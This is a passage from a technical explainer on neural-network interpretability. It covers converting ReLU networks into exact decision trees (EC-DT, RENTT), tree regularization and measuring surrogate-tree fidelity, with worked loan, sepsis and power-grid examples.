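| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 | x = 2 | 4.11 | 4 |

The network approximates x² with five straight lines, and the formulas show where it goes wrong. Its output is negative for x between about −0.12 and 0.21, although no square is negative. Aytekin notes that it didn't learn that x and −x have the same square. Its output is 0.88 at −1 and 0.64 at 1. The lines at the two ends also continue forever, so at x = 10 the network gives about 32 instead of 100. Testing the network on numbers from its training range would not have revealed that last error.

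This is a real explanation of a network, but it depends on the network having only one input. Aytekin's next example uses two inputs to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, and the tree's questions already combine both inputs, as in "Is −0.98x − 0.49y + 0.95 above zero?" Some of the tree's leaves contain no training data. The tree stores 39 numbers, compared with the network's 15, but needs only about 8 additions and multiplications per answer on average, compared with the network's 25.

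### Smooth activation functions and other layers

Aytekin says that a network with any activation function is a decision tree, but for smooth functions such as tanh, this is true only if the tree may be infinite. Aytekin treats a smooth curve as infinitely many straight pieces, which gives even a single unit infinitely many branches, and concedes that this might not be useful.

The practical alternative is to approximate the curve with a few straight pieces, but then the tree is no longer exact. Using more pieces makes the tree more accurate but much larger. With r pieces per unit, n units can produce up to rⁿ leaves, so ten units with five pieces each can produce about 9.8 million, compared with 1,024 for ten ReLU units. A smooth function in the output layer doesn't cause this problem, because a program can apply it to the result of the leaf's formula.

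Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, can also be converted this way, but each position counts as a separate unit. Sixty-four filters of 3 × 3 pixels on a 32 × 32 image make 57,600 units, each of which adds a level to the tree. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, takes six pairwise comparisons for every group of four. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, needs a level for every unit at every step. The attention layers of language models can't be converted this way because they multiply numbers that each depend on the input, so the result is not linear.

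### EC-DT

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) presents a program that does this conversion, called EC-DT (Exact-Convertible Decision Tree). It builds the full tree, with an on and an off branch for every unit. For each leaf, it then works through the layers, sets the weights leaving any switched-off unit to zero, and multiplies out the remaining weights. This gives each leaf a rule consisting of a list of inequalities and a formula for the output.

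The researchers tested EC-DT on 16 standard data sets, with 100 networks for each. The networks had two hidden layers of five units, which allow 1,024 patterns. After a standard pruning step, the trees had between 10 and 81 leaves on average and the same accuracy as the networks. For comparison, the researchers used C5, a successor to C4.5, to grow ordinary trees that imitated the same networks.

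| Task | Network and EC-DT accuracy | C5 accuracy | EC-DT leaves | C5 leaves | EC-DT conditions per leaf | C5 conditions per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which way a scale tips | 95.1% | 78.0% | 20.4 | 19.0 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| Whether a pixel shows skin | 94.4% | 86.8% | 28.9 | 48.3 | 11.0 | 2.6 |
| Whether a banknote is genuine | 99.8% | 98.2% | 45.7 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Whether a room is occupied | 98.9% | 98.9% | 13.5 | 2.5 | 11.0 | 1.2 |

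On the scale task, the exact tree preserves much of the network's behavior that the ordinary tree misses. On the room task, an ordinary tree that usually needs only one or two questions is as accurate as the network. The exact tree has more than ten leaves because it also reproduces details of the network that rarely change its answer.

Even a single rule from an exact tree is hard to read. One C5 rule for skin says that a pixel shows skin if its blue value is above 92, its green value at most 157 and its red value above 231. EC-DT's rule has 11 conditions, all of them about weighted sums of the three colours. One of them is

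0.28 × blue + 0.35 × green − 0.47 × red > −4.00

Nguyen and colleagues accept that such rules are less interpretable. They suggest instead drawing each rule as a region on a map of colours, with red held fixed. That works for three inputs, but a loan application with 20 inputs would need a drawing in 20 dimensions.

They also propose a compromise called Deep C-Net, which keeps the exact questions for the earlier layers and uses C5 for the step from the last hidden layer to the answer. For banknotes, this reduced the tree from 46 leaves to 4, and accuracy fell only from 99.84% to 99.74%. On the skin task, accuracy fell to 86.8%, no better than C5's.

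### RENTT

EC-DT builds every branch before it removes any, so it soon runs out of memory. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that avoids this, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation). RENTT runs every available example through the network and records which units are on. It then works through the layers and creates only the branches that at least one example follows. At each node it stores the effective weights and the examples that arrive there.

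The researchers timed both programs on three small classification tasks and fitted a curve to the results for the larger networks.

| | EC-DT | RENTT |
|---|---|---|
| Running time grows with | units to the power of 18.9–19.0 | units to the power of 1.3–1.5 |
| Memory grows with | units to the power of 8.6–8.7 | units to the power of 1.7–1.9 |
| Estimated time for 10,000 units | over 10⁵⁷ seconds | about 3 to 30 minutes |
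| Estimated memory for 10,000 units | over 10²³ GB | 31 to 630 GB |

Doubling the number of hidden units multiplies RENTT's running time by less than three and EC-DT's by about 500,000. The last two rows extrapolate the curves far beyond the networks that EC-DT could convert. They probably underestimate EC-DT's running time, since its full tree doubles in size with every added unit.

Much of RENTT's advantage comes from using small data sets, because its tree can't have more leaves than there are examples. One of the three tasks was to classify the 150 flowers in the Iris data set, so the tree for that task has at most 150 leaves, whether the network has 20 units or 10,000. The number of leaves in a full tree for 10,000 units could be 3,011 digits long. The estimate of 3 to 30 minutes therefore applies to small data sets, and a million examples could take far longer.

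Leaving out branches also weakens the guarantee. The tree gives exactly the network's output for the examples used to build it, but it has no path for a new applicant whose activation pattern none of those examples produced. The program can add a path, but it needs the original network's weights to do so. Monke and colleagues mention the safer option of leaving out only the patterns that no input can produce. The tree would then be exact everywhere, but it would require much more time and memory.

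How often new patterns turn up depends on the network. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, found that almost every image produced its own pattern in well-trained networks of several common designs, as in the first layer of Mouton and Davel's networks. For such a network, RENTT would build a tree with nearly one leaf per training image, and most new images would probably need a new branch. The tree would be more a log of the network's past calculations than a general description of it. In the narrowest network that He and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, however, nearly all the images shared a small number of patterns.

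### Reading an exact tree

An exact tree avoids one problem with surrogates, which can use inputs that the network doesn't. For the bank's network, the exact tree would give missed payments a weight of zero at every leaf, so an auditor could see that only the surrogate uses them. The exact tree's splits also test the network's own units in order, so it follows the network's computation as well as matching its outputs.

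But that process is as hard to understand as before. For the network with 20 inputs and 128 hidden units, each question contains 20 weights and a constant. A path has 128 questions, and with the formula at its leaf it contains 2,709 numbers. Explaining the decision for one applicant therefore takes about half as many numbers as the whole network contains. Monke and colleagues write that their trees are "too complex to understand" without further simplification, and they didn't test the trees with users.

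Some of this complexity has nothing to do with the network's decisions. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studies how well a network with one hidden layer can reproduce an ordinary tree. The tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Such a network can't reproduce the jump exactly, but it can approximate it by bending its score more and more sharply. Kumar also constructs a smooth score that gives exactly the same decisions as a tree's rule when compared with a fixed cut-off. Many other scores would do the same. So a network may have learned a rule that takes two questions to state and still have an exact tree with thousands of leaves, most of them describing bends in the score that never change a decision.

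The tree can still help a developer by showing how many training examples reached each leaf, and therefore where the network had little training data. Sudjianto and colleagues treat leaves with a single example as a serious fault in large networks and merge them with similar neighbours, which changes some of the network's outputs. Monke and colleagues found that some of their networks used the same linear formula for all the data, so an ordinary linear model would have done the same job.

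### Feature importance from the leaves

Since the trees are too hard to read, Monke and colleagues summarise them by feature importance, a score for how much each feature matters. They take two scores from the leaf that an input reaches. A feature's effect is its weight in the leaf's formula, and its contribution is that weight times the feature's value. In the invented network, the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 0 reaches the leaf with the formula −3x₁ − 9x₂ + 14. The effects are −3 and −9, and the contributions are −9 and 0. So x₂ has the larger effect but contributes nothing, because its value is zero.

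These numbers describe the network exactly, but calculating them for a single input doesn't require a tree. The weights at the leaf are the network's gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input. As Lee and Jaakkola note, this gradient is constant within each linear region, and standard software can calculate it in one run of the network. The tree also groups the inputs that share a formula. To get a global figure, RENTT averages over these groups equally, so a leaf with one example counts as much as a leaf with a thousand.

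Monke and colleagues compared their method with LIME and with SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. For the first comparisons, they trained networks to reproduce almost perfectly two functions whose correct answers they knew.

The first function was the absolute value of x, whose slope is −1 below zero and 1 above it. RENTT's effects equaled these slopes exactly. SHAP's values differed from RENTT's contributions by a constant 0.5, because SHAP measures from the average prediction and RENTT from zero. LIME's values formed plateaus whose shape depended on its settings.

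The second function was four times one feature, plus a second feature, plus a tiny amount of a third. RENTT again found an effect of 4 for the first feature, and for single inputs SHAP agreed with it apart from the constant. Two global methods rated the first feature much more than four times as important as the second: 17 times for Shapley Effects (0.057 against 0.0034) and 20 times for SAGE (0.054 against 0.0027). Monke and colleagues count this as an error, but Shapley Effects measures how much of the output's variance comes from each feature, and that variance grows with the square of the feature's weight. A feature with four times the weight should be 16 times as important, which is close to what both methods found.

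On real data sets, the methods' results differed much more. For regression tasks, the differences between RENTT and the other local methods were about 1.5 to 5.5 times the typical size of the values, and for classification they reached about 100 times. Monke and colleagues treat RENTT's values as the ground truth and conclude that the others are wrong. Part of the gap in classification may come from a difference in units, since RENTT explains the score before the network converts it into a probability. Monke and colleagues also found that LIME and SHAP often gave different values for a network and for its equivalent tree. Both methods use only a model's outputs, and the two models' outputs are the same, so the difference must come from random sampling or the test setup.

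The methods also describe the effects of different changes. A leaf's formula covers small changes to an input that leave every unit on or off as it was. SHAP measures the effect of replacing some of an applicant's values with typical ones, which is often a large enough change to switch units and lead to another leaf. The original leaf's formula could therefore be wrong for the same applicant with twice the income, even though it describes the network exactly at the present income.

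## Training the network so that a small tree can describe it

The exact tree of a network is usually far too large to read. Ordinary training adjusts the weights only to reduce errors, so it does not favour a network that a tree of five questions could describe over an equally accurate one that would need 5,000. Yet networks with quite different weights often reach similar accuracy, and some may be much easier to describe than others. To find these, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) proposed tree regularization in *Beyond Sparsity*. It penalises the network during training if a tree needs many questions to imitate it. Neural-backed decision trees also add a term to the training loss, but unlike tree regularization, they replace the network's last layer.

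### The penalty

Instead of minimising only the prediction error, the training program minimises

prediction error + λ × (average number of questions)

To find the average, the program runs the current network on the training examples, grows an ordinary tree on its answers, prunes the tree, and counts the questions each example passes on the way to its leaf. In the loan tree, 850 applicants answer two questions and 150 answer three, so the average is 2.15. If the network refused all 400 applicants with a high debt ratio, the tree would need only one question for them, and the average would fall to 1.6. Training favours this change if it adds less than 0.55λ to the prediction error. The network would then refuse the 67 high-debt applicants it currently approves. Tree regularization can therefore change the bank's decisions, unlike pruning a surrogate tree, which changes only how they are described.

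Gradient descent can't reduce this average directly, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't affect it, as with the thresholds of an ordinary tree. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, smaller network, called the estimator. Like the I-Net, it takes all the weights of the main network as input, but it outputs only a prediction of the average number of questions. This prediction changes smoothly with the weights, so it can replace the true average in the loss.

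The estimator learns from pairs, each consisting of a set of weights and the average measured for them, which the program collects while the main network trains. At first there are too few pairs, so the program adds some from random weights and from separate training runs without the penalty. Later it discards the oldest pairs because the main network's weights have changed since they were collected.

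Penalising the average number of questions rather than the total allows a tree to have a few long branches for unusual cases. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) also tried penalising the total, but this worked less well because a stronger penalty tended to turn an accurate network with a long tree straight into a poor one with a trivial tree. However, the average measures only the effort of following one case, so penalising it may help a refused applicant but do little for a regulator who needs to understand the whole tree.

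### Accuracy at a given tree length

In an artificial task with a known rule, a strong penalty produced a network whose tree had three questions and correctly matched the rule. Seven of ten training runs gave the same tree, and the other three gave similar ones. With a weak penalty, the trees differed widely from run to run.

The real tasks in *Beyond Sparsity* were to predict five outcomes for 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, to predict 15 outcomes for 53,236 patients with HIV, and to pick out consonants such as "b" and "g" in recordings of 630 speakers. The networks were recurrent, with up to 100 units. The measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model 1. These are some of the results for speech:

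| Model | Average questions in the tree | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tree, trained on the correct answers | 59.2 | 0.867 |
| Network without penalty | 69.0 | 0.962 |
| Network, λ = 10 | 46.7 | 0.929 |
| Network, λ = 500 | 28.4 | 0.900 |
| Network, λ = 700 | 25.1 | 0.863 |
| Network, λ = 1,000 | 17.2 | 0.708 |
| Network, λ = 6,000 | 11.1 | 0.544 |

With λ at 500, the network is more accurate than the plain tree, and its own tree is half as long. But that tree still averages 28 questions, which is too many. In 2021, Wu and colleagues wrote that people may be able to follow trees that average up to 10 questions, but that beyond 20, following them becomes extremely difficult if not impossible. On this task, a penalty strong enough to bring the average near 10 makes the network little better than guessing.

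For the networks, the table also pairs the number of questions for the surrogate tree with the AUC of the network itself. A person who works through the 28 questions gets the tree's answer, which isn't guaranteed to be as accurate as the network's.

The sepsis results were mostly better. With λ at 2,000, the network beat plain trees on four of the five outcomes but did worse on the fifth, whether a patient is on a ventilator (0.834 against 0.851). Its trees averaged 48 questions for all five outcomes together, against 76 for the plain ones. The usual penalties, which only keep the weights small, did worse than tree regularization wherever the trees were short. On one of the HIV outcomes, the difference in AUC was between 0.03 and 0.15 for trees of 10 to 15 questions.

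Wu and colleagues also combined a network with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that assigns each moment of a recording to one of a fixed number of states. The network only corrects the simpler model's errors, and the penalty applies only to the network. On speech, this hybrid reached an AUC of 0.929 with an average of 10 questions. This does not fully solve the problem in the table, because those questions describe only the corrections. The Markov model has 50 states, and a tree that imitates a standalone Markov model of that size takes 64 questions on average.

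### How often the tree and the network agree

*Beyond Sparsity* states that the trees give the same prediction as their networks in about 85–90% of test cases, but the individual figures range from 81% for deaths in hospital among the sepsis patients to 93% for three of the other outcomes. The figure for speech was 85%. Some disagreement is unavoidable on the sepsis data because the published trees test only measurements from a single hour, while a recurrent network also carries over information from earlier hours.

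Where one answer is much more common than the other, even 93% may not be impressive. One published tree predicts whether a sepsis patient gets the maximum dose of drugs that raise blood pressure. The network it imitates gave the same answer for 99,243 of 100,852 training cases, so a tree with no questions at all would have agreed with it 98.4% of the time. (The fidelity figures come from smaller networks, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.)

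An intensive-care doctor still found the trees useful. The doctor thought the ventilation tree's reliance on measures of breathing was sensible, but was surprised that the tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. Explanations are hoped to produce such discoveries, but with fidelity at 81%, the odd pattern might have been present only in the tree and not in the network.

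### The cost of the estimator

On the speech data, one pass through the training examples took 3,977 seconds with tree regularization and 2,116 seconds with a standard penalty. Most of the difference came from retraining the estimator. Retraining it only once every 25 passes lowers the average to 2,191 seconds per pass, about 4% more than with the standard penalty.

When a network trains quickly, updating the estimator takes most of the training time. In a later test on intensive-care data, an ordinary pass took 2.4 seconds and updating the estimator took 27 seconds. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, acknowledge that the estimator's predictions had been very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often produced different networks, which made the original method unreliable. They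 improved the estimator by adding artificial pairs that mix the weights from recent training steps, and by fixing the random choices in the tree-building program so that the same network always gets the same tree. Each change cut the estimator's average squared error by more than three quarters.

Size is a harder problem, because the estimator needs an input for every weight in the main network. In one later application, the main network had 126,452 weights and the estimator's first layer had 1,000 units, so that layer alone had about 126 million weights. Wu and colleagues describe their method as suitable for networks with hundreds of units. It is hard to see how such an estimator could work for a network with billions of weights.

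### A separate tree for each region

Requiring a single short tree to describe the whole network may be too strict when the network handles very different kinds of patients. The regional method divides the inputs into regions in advance and fits a separate tree to the network's outputs in each. For sepsis, doctors suggested dividing the patients by the severity of their organ failure or by the type of ward. For HIV, the regions were four ranges of immune cell counts.

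The obvious penalty, the sum of the average path lengths in all the regions, made some regions trivial in tests, with the network giving everyone in them the same answer, while others stayed complicated. Penalising only the region with the longest average avoided this but made training about nine times longer, because the trees for two regions alternately grew and shrank. Wu and colleagues instead used a function called sparsemax, which spreads the penalty over the few regions with the longest averages. It subtracts the same number τ from every average and replaces negative results with zero, with τ chosen so that the resulting weights add up to 1. If three regions average 6, 5.6 and 3 questions, τ is 5.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so training shortens only the first two trees.

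On an artificial task with five regions, a network trained without a penalty classified 83.0% of test points correctly, and its tree used 17.9 questions on average. The original penalty reduced the average to 6.3 questions, with 84.5% accuracy. With the regional penalty, the average was 8.2 questions, but accuracy rose to 93.1%. The regional penalty also gave the most accurate networks among those with short trees on four standard datasets, including one on bank marketing and one on wine. Fidelity averaged 89% over these four and the two medical datasets.

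Wu and colleagues say it is essential for people to understand the regions, since otherwise nobody knows which tree applies to a case. But they let a clustering program choose the regions for the four standard datasets. Each outcome also needs a tree in each region, so fifteen HIV outcomes in four regions make 60 trees.

Some of the trees are very short. For patients with severe organ failure, the ventilation tree tests only whether a consciousness score is above 12.9. This test matched the network's output in all 11,903 training cases in that group. The tree is therefore a perfect explanation of the network's outputs, at least on those cases, but the match also means a hospital could use this threshold instead of the network for these patients and get the same outputs.

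### Power grids and other later work

Wang, Lu and colleagues applied tree regularization to a network that predicts whether a power grid will stay stable after a fault (*An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree*, 2024). Without the regularization, the network was right in 97.3% of cases and the tree describing it in 75.0%, and the two agreed in only 76.1%.

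The researchers also gave the tree extra features from textbook equations, such as a load multiplied by its voltage. Engineers can understand these features, and they let the tree express in one question a relation that would otherwise take many questions. The tree imitated the network's estimated probability of stability, not just its yes-or-no answer.

| Strength of penalty | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Fidelity without the extra features |
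|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 97.1% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 81.0% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 84.5% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 92.6% | 97.1% | 93.9% |
| 10 | 86.9% | 84.6% | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The best setting is probably 1, where the network loses about three percentage points of accuracy and the tree matches its predictions in 97.1% of cases. The last row has the highest fidelity, but its network is less accurate than a coin toss. A builder who can change the network as well as the tree can easily get high fidelity by ruining the network, so fidelity means little without the network's accuracy.

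Training can also penalise disagreement between the network and a simpler surrogate model, instead of length. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization With Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025) trains the two side by side, and adjusts the network partly to make it easier for the surrogate to match. When the researchers trained the network to reduce only its own prediction errors, the surrogate matched it less well. So training the two models at the same time isn't enough, and the network's training also has to give some weight to agreement.

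### Whether to keep the network

If a small tree describes a network well, a bank or hospital could use the tree instead of the network. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on readable models rather than on black boxes with explanations added. Rudin says that complex and simple models often differ little in accuracy when the data has meaningful features. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and understanding the results well enough to correct the data helped much more than the choice of algorithm. A model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

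Rudin also objects to the explanations themselves. If a tree agrees with a network 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and anyone looking for a fault has two models to check. If the tree agreed completely, nobody would need the network. This last point applies only to trees that people can read, since trees that exactly reproduce ReLU networks explain very little. Tree regularization is meant to produce small, readable trees, so the full argument applies to it.

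The case for keeping the network is that it predicts better than a tree alone, as it did on speech and on most of the sepsis outcomes. But any difference in accuracy between a network and its own surrogate tree must come from cases where the two disagree. On the power grid, at a strength of 1, they disagreed in 2.9% of cases and the network's accuracy was 1.7 points higher, so only the network was right in about 2.3% of cases and only the tree in about 0.6%. The tree therefore doesn't explain any of the cases where the network improves on it. Wu and colleagues accept this and even consider perfect fidelity undesirable, because they want the network to do better than the tree on difficult cases, which may well be the ones where a doctor most wants an explanation.

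The comparison with plain trees is also less demanding than it looks. Wu and colleagues grew theirs with a standard program based on CART, a method from 1984. Rudin specifically objects to comparing CART with modern networks, because it may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Programs that optimize the whole tree at once might close some of the gap, but nobody has shown this on the sepsis or speech data, and Rudin's own examples don't involve recordings or hourly measurements.

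One way to satisfy both sides is to train the network with the penalty, then discard it and keep the tree. For one sepsis outcome, the 2021 paper found that the surrogate trees of regularized networks were more accurate than CART trees of the same length grown directly from the data, especially at medium lengths. An HIV specialist who was shown one tree of each kind preferred the surrogate because it used more genetic information about the virus. This evidence is thin, since it comes from one outcome and one doctor, but it suggests that the method may be more useful for growing good trees than for explaining networks.

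If the hospital keeps the network, it can run the tree alongside it and have a doctor review every case where they differ, which at 90% fidelity is one patient in ten. The 2021 paper similarly recommends taking more care with such cases. The doctor would know that the tree's explanation fails for that patient, but would have no other explanation of the network's answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes hybrid models, which go further by leaving some inputs entirely to the network, as in the test on bird species. The explanation is then exact wherever the readable model decides, whereas a regularized network may agree with its tree for different reasons.

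All of this assumes that a short tree exists. For a task like recognising objects in photographs, an accurate tree would probably be large even with the penalty, and a large tree is no more readable than a network. A person could not study either for an hour and then work out its answers on paper from memory. The 2021 paper tried the method on small pictures of digits and clothes, using trees that test the average brightness of rectangular areas, but suggests that such areas may not be enough for richer photographs.

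The penalty might be useful even if nobody relies on the tree, because it could make the network simpler and easier to inspect by other means. The experiments measured how long the trees were and how well they matched the network, but not whether the network's own units became easier to understand.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. For the power grid, the report could list the network's 94.3% and its tree's 92.6%, and the operators could decide whether the extra 1.7 points justify using a model they can't read.

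## Measuring how closely a tree of a given size follows the network

A surrogate tree with more leaves can usually follow a network more closely, but it takes longer to read. Reports of fidelity should therefore include the size of the tree. The clearest way to compare sizes is to plot fidelity against the number of leaves.

### The fidelity curve

The analyst first sets some cases aside for testing. A tree-building program picks the questions that best fit its training cases, so the tree usually agrees with the network more often on those cases than on new ones. The loan tree's 92.4% agreement comes from the same 1,000 applicants the program used to grow the tree, so the figure is probably too high for new applicants.

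Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained their networks on 50% of the data, grew their trees on another 30%, chose the trees' settings on 10% and tested the finished trees on the last 10%. The two small portions have to be separate because the tree that scores best on one set of cases may have done so partly by luck. When the network controls a machine, consecutive states are often nearly identical, so the analyst should set aside whole runs for testing instead of single states.

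The analyst then grows a tree of each size and compares its answers with the network's on the cases reserved for choosing the size. The loan example has no spare applicants, but its table is enough to plot agreement against tree size for its 1,000 applicants.

| Leaves | Question added | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (approve everyone) | 58.2% |
| 2 | Debt ratio | 84.8% |
| 3 | Missed payments, for lower debt | 88.8% |
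| 4 | Missed payments, for high debt | 88.8% |
| 5 | Income, for high debt and none missed | 92.4% |

The fourth leaf doesn't make the tree match the network more closely, because the network refuses most high-debt applicants whether or not they have missed payments. But the income question below that split adds 3.6 points, so the analyst shouldn't stop growing the tree when the curve first flattens.

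The choice of tree size depends on how many leaves the reader can follow and how much fidelity each further leaf adds. The analyst then measures the chosen tree once on the test cases and reports its size and fidelity, along with the fidelity a larger tree would have achieved. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) gives such figures for networks that steer five simulated drones. The drones move on a 20 × 20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets. The researchers grew a tree for each drone on 100,000 recorded decisions and tested it on 20,000 others.

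| Depth | Questions per drone | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | not reported | 91.2% |
| 12 | not reported | 95.4% |
| 15 | about 1,800 | 97.9% |
| 20 | about 4,200 | 98.3% |

They chose depth 15. The last increase in depth more than doubles the number of questions and gains 0.4 points, which is less than the 1.2-point variation between their training runs. A tree with 1,800 questions is too long for a person to read, but these trees were meant for a verification program, which ran 71% slower with the larger ones.

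CART may not find the most faithful tree with a given number of leaves, so a low fidelity curve from CART doesn't prove that the network is hard to describe. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that programs that search for the best possible tree could also be used to find more faithful surrogates.

The number of test cases also limits how finely the analyst can compare trees. With fidelity f measured on n independent cases, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

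1.96 × √(f(1 − f) / n)

For 92.4% agreement on 1,000 cases, this is 1.6 points. For the loan tree's leaf with 60 applicants, where the tree and the network agree in 80% of cases, it is 10 points.

### Comparing the tree with a constant answer

The network approves 582 of the 1,000 applicants, so a "tree" that always answers "approve" already agrees with it in 58.2% of cases. One way to take this into account is to calculate

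(fidelity − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the fidelity of the best constant answer. For the loan tree, this gives (0.924 − 0.582) / 0.418 = 0.82. The tree removes 82% of the disagreements that the constant answer leaves. For the sepsis tree with a baseline of 98.4%, even a fidelity of 99% would remove only 38% of them.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) doesn't report a baseline, which makes its results hard to judge. The network chooses among 219 actions to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated grid of 14 substations, by changing how equipment is connected inside the substations. The researchers recorded only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, and used them to grow a tree of depth 18 with 100 leaves. In test states of the same kind, the tree chose the network's most probable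 action 78.3% of the time, and one of its three most probable actions 99.9% of the time.

The 78.3% agreement is less impressive than it looks, even with 219 actions to choose from. According to the paper, a single leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always recommends the same change at one substation. If that share is similar in the test states, the other 99 leaves cover only 10.4% of them, and a program that always recommended this change would agree with the network in at least 78.3 − 10.4 = 67.9% of the test states. The 99.9% is even harder to interpret, since the same action may be among the network's top three in nearly every state.

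The tree might also have matched the network better with cleaner training data. For each state, the researchers drew three actions at random according to the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with three different labels. A random forest of 100 trees agreed with the network's top action 63.3% of the time, which was worse than the single tree, and they suspect this noise is the reason.

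### Fidelity in each leaf

Average fidelity can hide large differences within a tree. In the loan tree, fidelity is 97% for the 500 applicants with lower debt and no missed payments, but 70% for the 100 with lower debt and missed payments. If the bank refuses someone in the second group and cites the missed payments, the applicant could point out that the network approved 30 others who also had lower debt and missed payments, so the rule can't be the whole reason for the refusal.

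Printing the fidelity beside each leaf is helpful. State and colleagues treat this figure as the confidence of a surrogate's rule. But if it is computed from the training cases, it is usually too high, for the same reason as the overall figure, and the overestimate is largest in small leaves.

In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) hold out a third of the training data when building the tree and use it to correct the figures. Suppose 40 held-out applicants reach a certain leaf, and the network agrees with the tree on 30 of them. When a new applicant reaches the leaf, the network's answer isn't yet known, so the program calculates the leaf's fidelity for both possible outcomes. It is 31 out of 41, or 75.6%, if the network agrees with the tree, and 30 out of 41, or 73.2%, if it doesn't. These two figures are the ends of the leaf's interval. If only four held-out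 applicants had reached the leaf and the network had agreed on three, the interval would run from 60% to 80%. A wide interval therefore shows that the figure rests on few cases.

The full method, Venn-Abers prediction, also ranks the leaves by the share of training cases to which the network gave a particular answer, such as "approve". If the extra cases contradict the ranking of neighbouring leaves, it pools those leaves and calculates one interval for all of them.

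The researchers tested this on 25 datasets with two possible answers. Without the correction, the trees' fidelity estimates were 6 percentage points too high on average. The worst case was a dataset of sonar signals, where the estimate was about 91% and the real fidelity was 71.5%. With the correction, the average error fell to less than one point, and the real fidelity on every dataset lay within that dataset's average interval. These checks cover whole datasets and groups of similar estimates, so the estimate for an individual leaf may still be off. The correction didn't make the trees more faithful, as average fidelity was 88% with and without it.

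In a larger example, a network with five hidden layers predicted whether a molecule blocks an enzyme that helps the body break down drugs. One leaf of its tree contained molecules that dissolve easily in water. The tree predicted that these would not block the enzyme, with a fidelity between 96.1% and 100%. A chemist can take this rule as a good summary of the network's answers and compare it with what is known about the enzyme. Another leaf had a fidelity interval from 45.1% to 65.6%. The tree captures no pattern in the network's answers there, so the chemist should ignore its prediction.

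Members of the same group may end up in many leaves, so fidelity must be measured separately for each group. Balagopalan and colleagues calculated how far fidelity for the worst-served group falls below the average. For small trees that imitated a network predicting who passes the bar exam, fidelity for one of five racial groups was 11.5 points below the average. The gap was only about one point on three other datasets, covering income, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always a minority, and growing the tree on equal numbers from each group did not reliably help.

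### Networks that no small tree can follow

Some networks have no small faithful tree, however good the tree-building program is. Suppose a network receives ten yes-or-no inputs and answers "yes" if an odd number of them are "yes", a function called parity. Changing any one input changes the answer. If a path leaves out even one input, the network answers "yes" to half of the combinations that reach its leaf and "no" to the other half. Each leaf gives only one answer, so this leaf is right half the time. An exact tree must therefore test all ten inputs on every path, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves.

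A tree that does only part of this work gains little. If all input combinations are equally common, a full tree of depth 9, with 512 leaves, agrees with the network in exactly 50% of cases, the same as a constant answer. A lopsided tree that tests all ten inputs on some paths and stops early on others can do better, but even with 513 leaves it reaches only 75%. CART would also have no basis for choosing its first split, because no input on its own helps predict the network's output.

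Yet a small network can compute parity. If s is the number of inputs that are "yes", then

max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2) − … − 2 max(0, s − 9)

is 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even. For s = 3, for example, it is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Each term is one ReLU unit, so the network needs ten hidden units and 121 weights and constants. The tree is large only because its questions test one input at a time. If it could ask about s, it would need 11 leaves, and if it could ask whether s is odd, it would need two.

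Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026), in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, found a less extreme case of the same problem. The models had to predict, from coefficients alone, whether a polynomial with x⁵ as its highest power has one, three or five real roots (values of x where it equals zero). On 40,000 random polynomials, networks reached a balanced accuracy of 84.3% and ordinary trees 59.9%. Balanced accuracy gives each of the three classes equal weight, so guessing scores 33%.

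The researchers then gave the trees an extra input, the number of times the polynomial's value changes sign from one turning point of its curve to the next. Each change means that the curve has crossed zero between those two points. With this input, the trees' accuracy jumped to 84.2%.

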